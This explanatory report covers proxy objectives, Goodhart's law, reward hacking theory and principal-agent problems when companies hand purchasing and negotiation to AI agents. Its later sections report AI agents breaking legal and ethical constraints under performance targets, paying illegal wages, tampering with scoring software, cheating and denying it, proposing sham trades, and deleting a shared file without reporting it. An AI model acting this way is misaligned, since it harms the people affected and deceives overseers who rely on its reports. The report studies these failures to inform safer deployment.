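# Proxy objectives and cascading failures when organisations delegate planning to AI agents

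## Delegating planning to AI agents across organisations

An AI agent is a software system that receives an objective, plans steps towards it, carries them out with tools such as email, databases and ordering systems, and adjusts its plan based on the results. Organisations now use these agents to buy, sell, schedule and negotiate, sometimes dealing with another organisation's agent. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The goal is what the principal wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. The proxy objective is the measurable or written substitute for that goal that the agent pursues.

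An agent can meet its proxy objective without achieving the goal behind it. For example, an agent told to cut purchasing cost can do so but leave its principal with unreliable suppliers or a warehouse full of unwanted stock. Because orders, prices and promises pass between companies, the harm can spread beyond the company that chose the proxy, and sometimes a proxy fails only because of what other companies' agents do. A cascade is a failure in one organisation's agent that causes failures in the agents or operations of others.

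### The loop of planning, acting and observing

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the Gradient Institute for the Australian government's industry department, uses the word "agent" only for systems that run a loop. The system plans how to make progress on its task, acts with the tools available, observes the outcome, and repeats. A large language model does the planning. The software around it, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and returns the outcomes to the model as new input. The harness can also pause the loop at set points until a person approves the next step.

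An agent differs from older automation because it works in a loop, choosing each step after seeing the result of the last. A conventional reordering program orders 500 cartons whenever stock falls below 200, and someone at the company chose both numbers. An agent told to lower the cost of cartons might ask three suppliers for quotes, learn that the price per carton drops at 5,000, ask a fourth supplier to match that price, and order 5,000, a quantity nobody at the company chose. The company has delegated the planning as well as the labour, so the result depends far more on the wording of the objective, and on any limits the principal thought to add, than it does with the reordering program.

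According to Reid and colleagues, agents work best where software can check the result quickly, as in programming. They struggle more with long-range planning, where early errors compound and no reference answer shows whether a plan was the best one. Purchasing falls between the two. The invoice shows the price immediately, but the consequences of relying on a fragile supplier may take a year to appear. The observing step therefore gives the agent plenty of information about the proxy but little about the goal.

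### When the other agent belongs to someone else

A company can read the instructions of the agents it runs, inspect their logs and switch them off, but it cannot do any of this to a counterparty agent, meaning one that acts for another organisation in the same dealings.

Much of the secrecy is legitimate. A buyer has good reason to hide the highest price it would pay, and a law firm's agent is not allowed to share privileged documents with another firm. But each side then has to infer what the other's agent is doing from its messages, and current agents are poor at checking those messages. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 recorded runs across 488 scenarios in which agents with separate principals and private instructions had to complete a task together. They found no run in which an agent, on its own initiative,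 went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Agents did so only where the rules of the exchange forced them to. The team tagged the runs largely by automated analysis, which may have missed some behaviour, and makes claims about which failures occur, not how often. Even so, an absence across that many runs is hard to attribute to chance.

A company cannot correct another company's agent. If a supplier's agent misreads a delivery date, the buyer can complain, refuse to deal or take its own agent offline, but it cannot edit that agent's instructions. The buyer also cannot test the combined system in advance, because it has only its own half.

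The other difficulty is that commitments between organisations are harder to reverse. Reid and colleagues give the example of a procurement agent with authority to spend $20,000 on server hardware. Partway through several days of bargaining, the principal notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Within a single company, someone would reverse the transaction. When the seller is another company, it may already have allocated stock or engaged subcontractors, and the buyer must go through the marketplace's dispute process, which runs at human speed.

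The same authors use the term "specification-execution gap" for the difference between what a principal intended by an instruction and how the agent interprets it at run time. Across organisations, the gap applies to promises as well as instructions. A company can sign an agreement to bargain fairly, but whether it keeps that agreement depends partly on tactics its agent chooses during a negotiation.

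### One governor, shared rules, or no common authority

How much a company can do about these problems depends on the governance the two agents share. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings by the minimum governance common to any two agents that interact.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent and can impose any rules on them. For example, a retailer may run both the stock agent that sends requests and the purchasing agent that receives them. Errors still spread from one agent to the next, but one organisation has the power to stop them.

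Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment and accept a common set of rules. The participants may write the rules themselves, as in a standing supply contract, or a mediating party may set them, as the operator of an online marketplace does. The participants' interests may coincide, as when banks pool signals of fraud, or diverge, as when a buyer and a seller haggle. Each organisation governs its own agents, while the shared framework can provide things that no organisation could establish alone, such as agreed meanings for words like "delivery" or a cooling-off period before a deal becomes final. Most trade between established companies would fall under this arrangement, since a contract or a platform's terms usually govern it.

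In open environments, no single authority governs both parties. An agent may not know whose interests the other party serves, or even whether that party is software. Reid and colleagues recommend treating every counterparty as possibly hostile, even if it seems cooperative.

A company can move between these settings without noticing and without changing its own software. For example, it might build a purchasing system on the assumption that people will reply on behalf of its suppliers. If one supplier then uses an agent to reply, the company becomes part of a multi-agent system that it only partly governs.

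### From the goal to the sub-task

The discussion so far has assumed that a principal has a settled goal, which is a simplification for an organisation. Owners may want returns over many years, while managers want to meet this year's budget. The purchasing department wants low prices, the sales department wants full shelves, and the warehouse wants less stock. Companies rarely resolve such conflicts, and instead manage them through budgets, habits, exceptions and occasional arguments. Nobody writes down how many pence off the unit price would justify a one per cent greater risk of running out. An experienced human buyer learns much of this from colleagues and knows when to call someone, but an agent has only what its instructions and records contain.

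Those instructions come at the end of a chain in which each step stands in for the one before it and leaves something out. Suppose a retailer's owners want lasting profit, so the board adopts a strategy of competing on price. To carry out the strategy, the finance department sets a target of cutting unit purchasing cost by five per cent this year. An employee then prompts the agent to find the lowest unit cost from approved suppliers. The agent breaks the prompt into sub-tasks, one of which is to collect quotes for a single product and take the cheapest.

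A little arithmetic shows how quickly the omissions add up. Imagine scoring every plan open to the retailer five times, by how well it serves the goal, the strategy, the target, the prompt and the sub-task. Let each set of scores correlate 0.9 with the set above it, which is a close match by the standards of business measurement, and let the errors at the four steps be independent of one another. The correlation between the sub-task and the goal is then

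0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66.

Squaring that figure gives about 43 per cent, the share of the variation in one set of scores that a linear prediction from the other accounts for. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a plan that scores two standard deviations above average on the sub-task will, on average, score only 1.3 standard deviations above average on the goal.

Assuming that errors are independent is fairly optimistic. If every level neglects the same thing because it is hard to measure, such as the reliability of supply, the errors accumulate in one direction. Correlations behave like the cosines of angles, and 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees. Four turns of that size in the same direction total about 103 degrees, which gives a correlation of about −0.23 between sub-task and goal. Plans that look better to the agent would then tend to be worse for the company,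 even though every level closely matched the one above it. Errors that offset each other would raise the correlation instead. Nobody has measured these correlations in a real company, and 0.9 is only an illustration.

There is evidence that the last links lose content. In the runs that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, agents passing sub-tasks to other agents frequently dropped, narrowed or broadened the principal's conditions, such as price ceilings, renewal caps and approval requirements. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a conceptual paper from Google DeepMind, suggests that such changes go uncaught because current systems comply with any request that does not violate a hard rule, so a small mismatch of intent passes from one agent to the next and travels further in longer chains.

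### A retailer, a supplier and a haulier

Three invented companies make the problem between organisations concrete. Each has given its agent a sensible-looking objective.

| Company | Goal | Proxy objective |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Goods on the shelf when customers want them, at a cost that leaves a profit | Cut unit cost |
| Supplier | Production that customers will pay for, this year and next | Keep the factory busy |
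| Haulier | Punctual deliveries at a profit | Fill the trucks |

The retailer's agent asks for a lower unit price. The supplier's agent offers one if the retailer takes three months' supply in a single order, because a long production run keeps the factory busy. The haulier's agent quotes its best rate for full trucks and holds back any that are not full. The retailer's agent accepts both offers. Unit cost falls, the factory runs at capacity, the trucks are full, and every dashboard shows a successful week.

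The retailer now pays to store three months of stock. Some of it goes out of fashion, and the retailer orders nothing the following quarter, so the factory stands idle. Deliveries run late whenever a truck waits for its last few pallets. No agent disobeyed its principal, and nobody broke into any system. If the supplier had told its agent to match production to sales in the shops, the retailer's objective might have done no harm.

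Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking the goal once the measure becomes a target. Unit cost may be a good guide to how well the retailer buys until an agent starts choosing orders to lower unit cost.

The principal-agent problem arises when a principal delegates a task to an agent whose motives differ from the principal's. In the classical theory, the agent is human. Delegation saves the principal's attention but becomes risky when objectives diverge and the agent's behaviour is costly to monitor, a point that *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) traces to Jensen and Meckling (1976).

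Tomašev and colleagues argue that an AI agent can diverge from its delegator's aims by pursuing an incomplete objective too well, even if it has no hidden agenda, as is probably the case for most present-day agents.

### How far organisations already do this

Negotiations in which only one side uses AI are well established. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) names Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as companies that run AI negotiators at scale, with binding terms. Reid and colleagues add that Walmart's agents, supplied by Pactum, bargain within set parameters with people who represent the suppliers. They also report that HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates for operators including DHL and Ryder, mostly with people who represent the carriers.

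Their wider view of mid-2026 is cautious and based on conversations with a selection of companies, including insurers, financial firms and online marketplaces. Most agents they heard about either helped staff internally, where a person or a test could check the output, or served customers within narrow limits. They had not yet seen an organisation deliberately connect agents across several business functions through explicit protocols.

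Suppliers appear to have begun using agents, judging by counts from one sourcing platform, Keelvar. Its founder, Holland, reports in *The Two-Sided Agentic Market in Enterprise Procurement* that agents operate 90 per cent of its sourcing events, each a round of requests, bids and awards. Suppliers' agents first bid to buyers' agents in December 2025, in 74 events. In July 2026 they did so in 1,420 events, roughly 8 per cent of that month's total, and freight was among the fastest-growing categories. Holland expects the share to pass half by the end of 2027, but he sells this software, so his forecast deserves more caution than his counts. The counts also considerably overstate how often planning agents bargain freely for different companies, because suppliers on Keelvar encode their pricing logic once and the agent applies it to each request, which is closer to an automatic price list than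 to the planning loop.

Many business leaders are willing to let AI agents negotiate for them, but few organisations have built the capability. The Paypers' *Visa research maps consumer and business readiness for agentic commerce* reports that 53 per cent of business decision-makers would let their agents negotiate prices or terms directly with other agents. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, many companies still use AI in purchasing only for research and shortlists. In *Most Procurement AI Investments Are Stalling*, Jain (2026) reports that 82 per cent of 240 senior procurement leaders surveyed were open to agents negotiating purchases on their behalf, but only 6 per cent had built the capability.

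## How a proxy objective separates from the goal

Officials and managers struggled with proxies long before anyone gave one to an AI agent. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in Britain, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials rely on it to control something. A central bank might see two quantities move together for years, try to steer one by setting the other, and find that they no longer move together. The social scientist Donald Campbell similarly observed that the more an indicator counts in public decisions, the more reason people have to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to measure.

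Neither man set out his idea formally, and later writers have extended both ideas beyond their original meaning. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a more exact version, in which a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. It identifies four mechanisms, regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial, which often operate together. How much they matter depends on how strongly someone optimises the proxy. An agent that can compare a thousand plans in a morning can optimise it much harder than a human buyer who compares three quotes. Most of these problems can arise with only one agent and one principal.

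### Noise in the measure

Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary measurement error. Suppose an agent ranks purchasing plans by estimated annual saving. The top plan may be the cheapest, or its estimate may have missed a delivery charge. Picking the highest estimate favours good plans, but it also favours plans whose savings are overestimated.

A simple model shows the size of the effect. Let the true value of the available plans follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let the error follow the same distribution, independently of the true value. Then

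proxy = goal + error,

and the proxy has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning plan scores about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6 on the proxy. Goal and error contribute equally to the spread, so on average half of that score is error. The plan's true value is about 2.3.

| Plans compared | Proxy score of the chosen plan | True value of the chosen plan | True value of the best plan available |
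|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

With this kind of noise, a longer search always gives the principal a better plan, but it also widens the gap between the value the proxy predicts and the value the principal gets. The noise explains why savings are smaller than predicted, but it can't explain why a company would end up worse off than before.

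Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a theoretical paper on agents that are part of the world they act on, treats it as the easiest kind to overcome, since Bayes' rule gives the right discount for a high score. In the example, the principal should halve every score. This corrects the budget forecast but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the agent still picks the same plan. The correction changes the choice only when some estimates are noisier than others.

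The reassuring result depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the same equation and finds only a very weak effect when the errors are normal. If the errors instead follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, enormous errors are rare but not negligible, and among the top-scoring options a higher proxy score goes with a lower true value.

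Purchasing data probably contain errors like that. Most estimates are off by a few per cent, but occasionally a supplier quotes a price per item and the agent reads it as a price per carton. If one plan in 500 in the model also has a gross error of 20 points, an agent that compares 20 plans will usually meet no such error, and the true value of its choice averages about 1.3. An agent that compares 1,000 plans has an 86 per cent chance of meeting at least one. When it does, it will always choose a plan with the error, so the true value of its choice averages only about 0.6 overall. The larger search therefore gives about half the benefit, though the result is still better than the average plan. The agent would do worse than a random choice only if high proxy scores were correlated with something bad.

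### Beyond the range of experience

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system into conditions where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* compares it to the difference between interpolating within data and extrapolating beyond them.

Suppose a retailer has never ordered more than 1,000 cartons at a time. An order of *q* thousand cartons saves £100 × *q* on price and adds £5 × *q*² in storage and waste. Even at 1,000 cartons, the extra cost is only £5 against a saving of £100, so an analyst could sensibly ignore it and tell the agent to maximise the price saving. The company's net gain is highest at 10,000 cartons, where the saving is £1,000 and the extra cost is £500. At 20,000, the extra cost equals the saving. At 30,000, the agent reports a saving of £3,000 while the company loses £1,500 overall.

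Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency. The formula stayed the same, but a term that was too small to notice at first came to dominate. They distinguish it from a change in regime, where the relationship changes beyond some point. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit. In purchasing, the limit might be the warehouse's capacity. Another pallet costs almost nothing to store until the shelves are full, and then the company has to rent a second building. Data from when the warehouse was half empty would not reveal that cost, although a person who had walked round the building might well think of it.

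### Changing the measure without changing the goal

In the cases so far, the agent has only chosen among plans, but it can also act on the things its principal measures. Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention raises the proxy through a causal path that bypasses the goal, or breaks the link between the proxy and the goal.

Suppose that suppliers who deliver reliably receive few complaints, and that software rates suppliers by the number of complaints they receive. The company asks its agent to raise the average rating. The agent could add a long form to the complaints procedure, which would reduce complaints and raise ratings while deliveries remained as late as before. It could also edit the ratings in the database, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation.

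A proxy may track a goal only because both have the same cause, in which case improving the proxy directly might not help the goal. For example, good management may lead suppliers both to answer emails quickly and to deliver on time. An agent that asks every supplier to set up automatic replies gets faster answers but no better deliveries. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language model training. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a model that learns to predict quality may reward length. Training a language model to score well on it then produces longer answers that are no better.

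Manheim and Garrabrant stress that the causal effect can occur even when the original relationship is understood correctly and with certainty. A developer can start with a perfect map of wind speeds and still make it inaccurate by building so many windmills that they slow the wind.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with different aims. A supplier who learns that a buyer's agent ranks offers by unit price can lower that price and recover the money through a handling fee. If the buyer pays a bonus for every defect a supplier finds and repairs, the supplier has a reason to produce more defects. Manheim and Garrabrant call this pattern the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story in which a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. The other party may also be a counterparty's AI agent, which can make a reasonable proxy fail in ways the proxy's owner could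 not have found alone.

An agent can work against its principal by manipulating the proxy it is supposed to pursue. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not test this because the models of 2022 were too weak to do it, and warned that its results might not hold for stronger models.

### What the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a proxy that measures some of what the principal cares about without error but omits the rest. Its model shows how optimising such a proxy can do damage even when every number the agent receives is correct.

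Suppose a retailer's agent has ten units of budget to divide between speed of delivery and quality. The retailer values both, with diminishing returns:

value = √speed + √quality.

The proxy counts only √speed.

| Speed | Quality | Proxy | Value to the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
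| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

If the agent starts at an even split and moves everything to speed, the proxy rises from 2.24 to 3.16 and value falls from 4.47 to 3.16. No other division of the ten units gives a lower value. The largest drop comes from moving the last unit, which adds 0.16 to the proxy and takes 0.84 from value.

The pattern is more misleading for a retailer that starts with one unit of speed. The proxy and value rise together for the first four units, so a trial of the agent would look like a success. The agent then keeps doing what worked in the trial, even after the proxy and value stop rising together.

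The same thing happens in the general model. The world has several attributes, and the principal's value increases with each of them. A resource constraint stops the agent from raising them all without limit, and each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall. The proxy increases with the attributes it counts and ignores the others. Value, proxy and constraint are all continuous functions. The first theorem then shows that if the agent pushes the proxy to its maximum and settles at some state, every omitted attribute will be at its floor. If one were above its floor, the agent could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute that counts, and score higher, so the proxy would not yet be at its maximum.

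Being at the floor may or may not be a disaster. The paper's main theorem gives conditions under which it is one:

- The assumptions of the general model hold, and the agent keeps optimising a fixed, incomplete proxy towards its highest feasible level.
- For every level of value, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and give at least that much value form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction always leads to something either impossible or undesirable.
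- The floor under at least one omitted attribute is low enough.

Under these conditions, optimisation eventually pushes value down to any level, however low. The theorem also implies that if compactness fails, an agent can push some incomplete proxy to its limit while value keeps returning to an acceptable level. The compactness condition is typically met when each attribute has diminishing returns or when each further gain in it is harder to obtain. Economists have studied a similar problem with human employees whose pay depends on only one of their tasks.

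The square-root example illustrates the first theorem but does not meet the conditions of the main one, because value in it can never fall below zero. An example that does meet them comes from Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper on when maximising a proxy does harm. Rewritten for purchasing, value is speed plus quality, and the constraint is

2^speed + 2^quality ≤ 20.

The best plan has about 3.32 units of both speed and quality, for a value of 6.64. If quality can't fall below zero, an agent that counts only speed ends with 4.25 units of speed and no quality. If quality can fall to −100, which might represent goods so dangerous that they lead to recalls and lawsuits, the agent ends with 4.32 units of speed and a value of about −96. It gives up 100 more units of quality to gain 0.07 units of speed because its objective doesn't include quality.

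Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find two ways to avoid this result. If the agent can hold every omitted attribute at its present level, and the proxy matches the principal's values for the remaining attributes, any gain in the proxy is also a gain for the principal. Alternatively, the principal can keep revising the proxy to include whatever matters most at the time. This works only if the agent does not waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the principal to keep up. Neth objects that both approaches require the principal to measure, or at least protect, attributes that were left out because nobody could measure them.

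### When a proxy is safe to optimise

The theorem describes the end of the process, and a company would prefer to know in advance whether a proxy could mislead an agent at all. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, answer with a strict definition. They compare policies, meaning rules that determine what an agent does in each situation. A proxy is unhackable if moving to a policy with a higher expected proxy score can never lower the expected true score. In symbols, a proxy P and a true objective T are hackable if there are two policies, *a* and *b*, for which

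P(a) < P(b) and T(a) > T(b).

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. Rewarding it for the attic and bedroom alone is safe in this sense, since no plan that scores higher on the proxy cleans fewer rooms. Rewarding it for the attic alone is unsafe, because cleaning only the attic would score higher than cleaning the other two rooms. As a rule of thumb, the omitted details must together matter no more than any single detail the proxy includes. "Cut unit cost" fails this test badly, because a penny off the price would have to matter at least as much as reliability, storage and quality combined.

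Skalse and colleagues then prove that unhackable proxies are very scarce. If the agent may use any policy, including ones that randomise between actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. Randomising lets the agent make small adjustments to its policy in any direction. Expected reward is linear in how often the agent takes each action in each situation, and when two linear functions rank policies differently, some small adjustment raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds when only policies that score close to the best on the proxy are considered.

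If the agent instead has a fixed, finite list of policies, some useful unhackable proxy always exists, as long as the policies differ in what they do. A company that makes its agent choose among six approved order plans therefore has a better chance of finding a safe proxy than one whose agent can split orders among suppliers in any proportion. The company would still have to work out which proxy is safe.

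Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict to be useful. It counts a proxy as hackable if any better policy scores lower on it than a worse one, even if the agent would never find those policies. By this definition, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable because solving climate change would score badly on it, which is no reason to worry about the robot. A hackable proxy may also never lead to hacking in practice. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and others in which optimising hand-built flawed proxies led to hacking in only five of nine settings.

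A looser definition compares the agent with current practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) treats a proxy as a measure that correlates with the true objective in the situations that an existing base policy produces. Under the resulting definition, as given in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), hacking is possible if the policy that maximises the proxy does worse on the true objective than the existing policy. For a purchasing department, the existing policy is whatever its human buyers do now. The test is whether the agent would leave the company worse off than the buyers would, which is much closer to what a manager wants to know.

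The two definitions can give different results. Suppose the retailer cares less about quality, so that value is √speed + 0.3 × √quality. An even split is worth 2.91, putting everything into speed is worth 3.16, and the best division, with a little over nine units on speed, is worth 3.30. The proxy is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition because shifting the last of the budget from quality to speed lowers value. Under the looser definition, a company that currently splits its budget evenly would not experience hacking, because the agent's all-speed plan is still better than the even split.

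Some proxies remain good however strongly the agent optimises them. If value is speed plus twice quality, a unit of either takes the same resources, and the proxy counts only quality, then putting all the resources into quality maximises both the proxy and value. The proxy omits speed, but quality adds twice as much value for the same resources.

Cases like this support Neth's doubt that proxies are harmful in themselves. Neth accepts that a simplified measure can be worth using when the full goal is too complicated to measure, and asks when maximising it does harm. The compactness condition is a poor guide to this. It can hold where optimising the proxy helps, as in the exponential example with a floor of zero, where an agent that starts with two units of each attribute raises value from 4 to 4.25. The condition can also fail where optimising the proxy is clearly harmful, as in the square-root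 example, because it excludes any goal whose value has a lower limit.

Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that every way of reaching the highest feasible value leaves at least one omitted attribute above its floor. Maximising the proxy then falls short of the best outcome. Actual Balance, the stronger condition, requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and that any feasible state with that attribute at its floor would be worse than today. Maximising the proxy then leaves the principal worse off than doing nothing. Most purchasing departments would probably meet Actual Balance, because their current suppliers are somewhat reliable and a company with completely unreliable suppliers would be worse off however low their prices.

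Even so, Neth's argument covers only where optimisation ends up, not how quickly it gets there. An agent that stops early may improve the outcome without doing any harm. Stopping at the right time is difficult because the principal has to notice that value is falling, and in purchasing the consequences can arrive months after the saving. Measuring the full goal also has a cost. In the original square-root example, measuring quality is worthwhile only if it costs less than 1.31, the difference between the best value of 4.47 and the 3.16 that the proxy delivers.

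### Agents under performance targets

The theorems assume an agent that maximises its proxy as far as it can. A language model told to cut costs might stop well before that point, because it has also been trained to respect laws and other people's interests. Experiments are needed to find out how far that training keeps restraining the model under pressure.

A benchmark of outcome-driven constraint violations tested 12 models, most of them from early 2026, in 40 scenarios. In each scenario, an agent carries out a multi-step job in an isolated computer environment, with a performance target that creates pressure to break an ethical, legal or safety constraint. Each scenario has a mandated version, which orders the agent to meet the target, and an incentivised version, which presents the target as an expectation or a condition of success and leaves the method to the agent. A panel of four models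 scored the severity of each agent's actions.

The rate of serious violations ranged from 0.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 per cent for Grok 4.20, and most models were at 25 per cent or above. Across 473 comparisons of the two versions, agents stayed within bounds in both 284 times and committed serious violations in both 109 times. In 50, only the direct order led to a violation. In the remaining 30, the agent behaved acceptably under the order but broke a constraint when it merely knew about the target. The benchmark's developers suggest that a blunt demand for a result can trigger a model's refusal training, while a softly worded target does not.

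Small changes in setting greatly affected how often agents committed violations. In two scenarios, agents had to check experimental data against statistical thresholds and write a report. They committed violations in 66.7 per cent of runs when preparing a journal submission and 4.5 per cent when preparing a grant renewal. A company's tests of its agent on one kind of report may not predict how it behaves on another.

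The developers also had each model judge the runs, including its own. In 247 of the 298 runs with serious violations, about 83 per cent, the model that had committed the violation rated it as unethical. Ignorance of the rules therefore explains few of the failures. It is less clear whether a model could have made this judgement while acting, because asking it to assess conduct strongly hints that something may be wrong. The percentages also can't predict how often agents misbehave at work, because the scenarios are artificial stress tests and no human checked the panel's scores.

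In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), agents in a simulated economy were given a cost target that tightened every ten periods until it fell below the legal minimum wage. Five of the eight models paid illegal wages. A comparison group faced the same conditions without the tightening target, so the violations can be attributed to the pressure it created. Compliance usually collapsed within a single phase, so a manager watching for a gradual rise in violations would notice the problem only after the damage was done. The models tested included older ones such as o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

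A high task success rate can hide the gap between a proxy objective and the goal. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) checked every step that agents took against rules drawn from regulations. Under combined pressures, GPT-5 succeeded at 98.2 per cent of tasks but had a compliance rate of only 35.2 per cent. Asking an agent to review its plans for violations may not help. In *Agentic Pressure*, Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026) gave agents tasks that required breaking a rule. GPT-4o followed fewer of the rules as the pressure rose, and when it had to review its plans first, it produced slightly more elaborate justifications for its violations.

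GPT-5 and GPT-4o are several generations old, but newer models are not reliably better. In the constraint benchmark's comparison of nine models with their predecessors, violation rates fell in five families and rose in four. The clearest increases were from 40.0 per cent for Grok 4.1 to 62.8 per cent for Grok 4.20, and from 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.1 to 21.2 per cent for GPT-5.5. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that all five models in a UK AI Security Institute test had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

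The most recent results come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the safety-testing company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, including by tampering with the software that scores them, a kind of manipulation that seemed out of reach in 2022. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. These rates are not comparable with those of the constraint benchmark, which puts agents under more pressure. Agents that rarely cheat on ordinary tasks may also still do so when given a demanding target. In *CoffeeBench*, Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026) found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra proposed sham trades to a rival firm when it had a revenue target to meet.

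*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Gray Swan case that closely resembles the omitted-attribute model. An agent had to free up space in a storage area that several software teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

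## What principal-agent theory explains about AI agents

Whoever set that storage task could learn of the deletion only by checking the agent's work. Economists have long studied the same difficulty with employees, directors and contractors. Principal-agent theory is the study of what people lose when they delegate decisions, and of which rewards, checks and rules reduce the loss. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal study, treats giving AI agents the right goals as a new case of the principal-agent problem. But economists built the theory around people who want wages and dislike effort, so some of its results may not apply to software.

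### Agency loss

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, divide the cost of delegating decisions into three parts. The principal can spend money on monitoring, which in their usage includes budget limits and operating rules as well as observation. The agent can spend money on bonding, meaning a guarantee of good conduct or of compensation for bad conduct. Some divergence between the agent's choices and the principal's interests usually remains, and they call its money value the residual loss. Then

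agency costs = monitoring + bonding + residual loss.

Later writers call the gap between the outcome a principal intended and the one it got "agency loss", a concept close to residual loss.

A well-managed company can accept some agency loss. Suppose an unchecked purchasing agent makes choices that cost its company £20,000 a year compared with the company's preferred choices. Reviewing only the largest orders costs £5,000 and cuts the loss to £8,000. Reviewing every order costs £18,000 and cuts the loss to £1,000. The total cost is £20,000 with no review, £13,000 with review of the largest orders and £19,000 with review of every order, so the company does best to review only the largest orders and accept the £8,000 loss.

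### Hidden action and hidden information

Hidden action, which economists also call moral hazard, arises when the principal sees the result but not what the agent did to produce it. The following gold mine example is adapted from *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026). A good find is worth $2,000 to the mine's owner and a poor one $500. Hard work raises the miner's chance of a good find from one third to two thirds, but the miner would need $30 to make the effort worthwhile. The owner can't see effort, so under a fixed wage the miner doesn't work hard and the owner expects $1,000 before wages.

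A bonus for good finds changes this. Hard work raises the chance of earning the bonus by about 33 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $90 to be worth $30 of effort. The owner then expects to receive $1,500 and pay out $60, leaving $1,440. If the owner could observe effort, it could pay $30 for hard work directly and keep $1,470, so hidden action costs the owner $30 even with the best bonus.

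Hidden information, or adverse selection, arises when, before a deal, the agent knows something relevant that the principal doesn't. The standard example is a used-car seller who knows the car's faults. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling.

Principal-agent theory describes problems of hidden action and hidden information, and both can arise when a company delegates purchasing to an AI agent. The agent may skip a check on a supplier's insurance, and the invoice will look the same as if it had done the check. A company choosing between two vendors' agents may not know how either behaves when a target becomes hard to meet.

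### Rewarding one thing while hoping for another

In 1975, the management scholar Steven Kerr collected cases in which organisations rewarded the wrong behaviour. The updated version of his paper, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), describes an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when they were underpaid and usually kept quiet when they were overpaid, so new staff soon learned to pay whenever they were in doubt.

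The company's pay rules made things worse, because they produced attendance instead of the performance the company hoped for. Outstanding workers got a 5 per cent rise, ordinary ones 4 per cent and grossly negligent ones 3 per cent, but anyone absent or late three times in six months lost the whole rise.

Another of Kerr's cases is from Broward County, Florida, where court-appointed experts judged whether elderly or disabled people could manage their own affairs. Psychiatrists earned $325 for finding someone incapacitated and $125 for finding them competent, which gave them a financial incentive to find incapacity. Of 598 proceedings begun and completed in 1993, 570 ended in that finding. It's impossible to tell from these figures how many of the findings were wrong, since families may bring mostly clear cases of incapacity.

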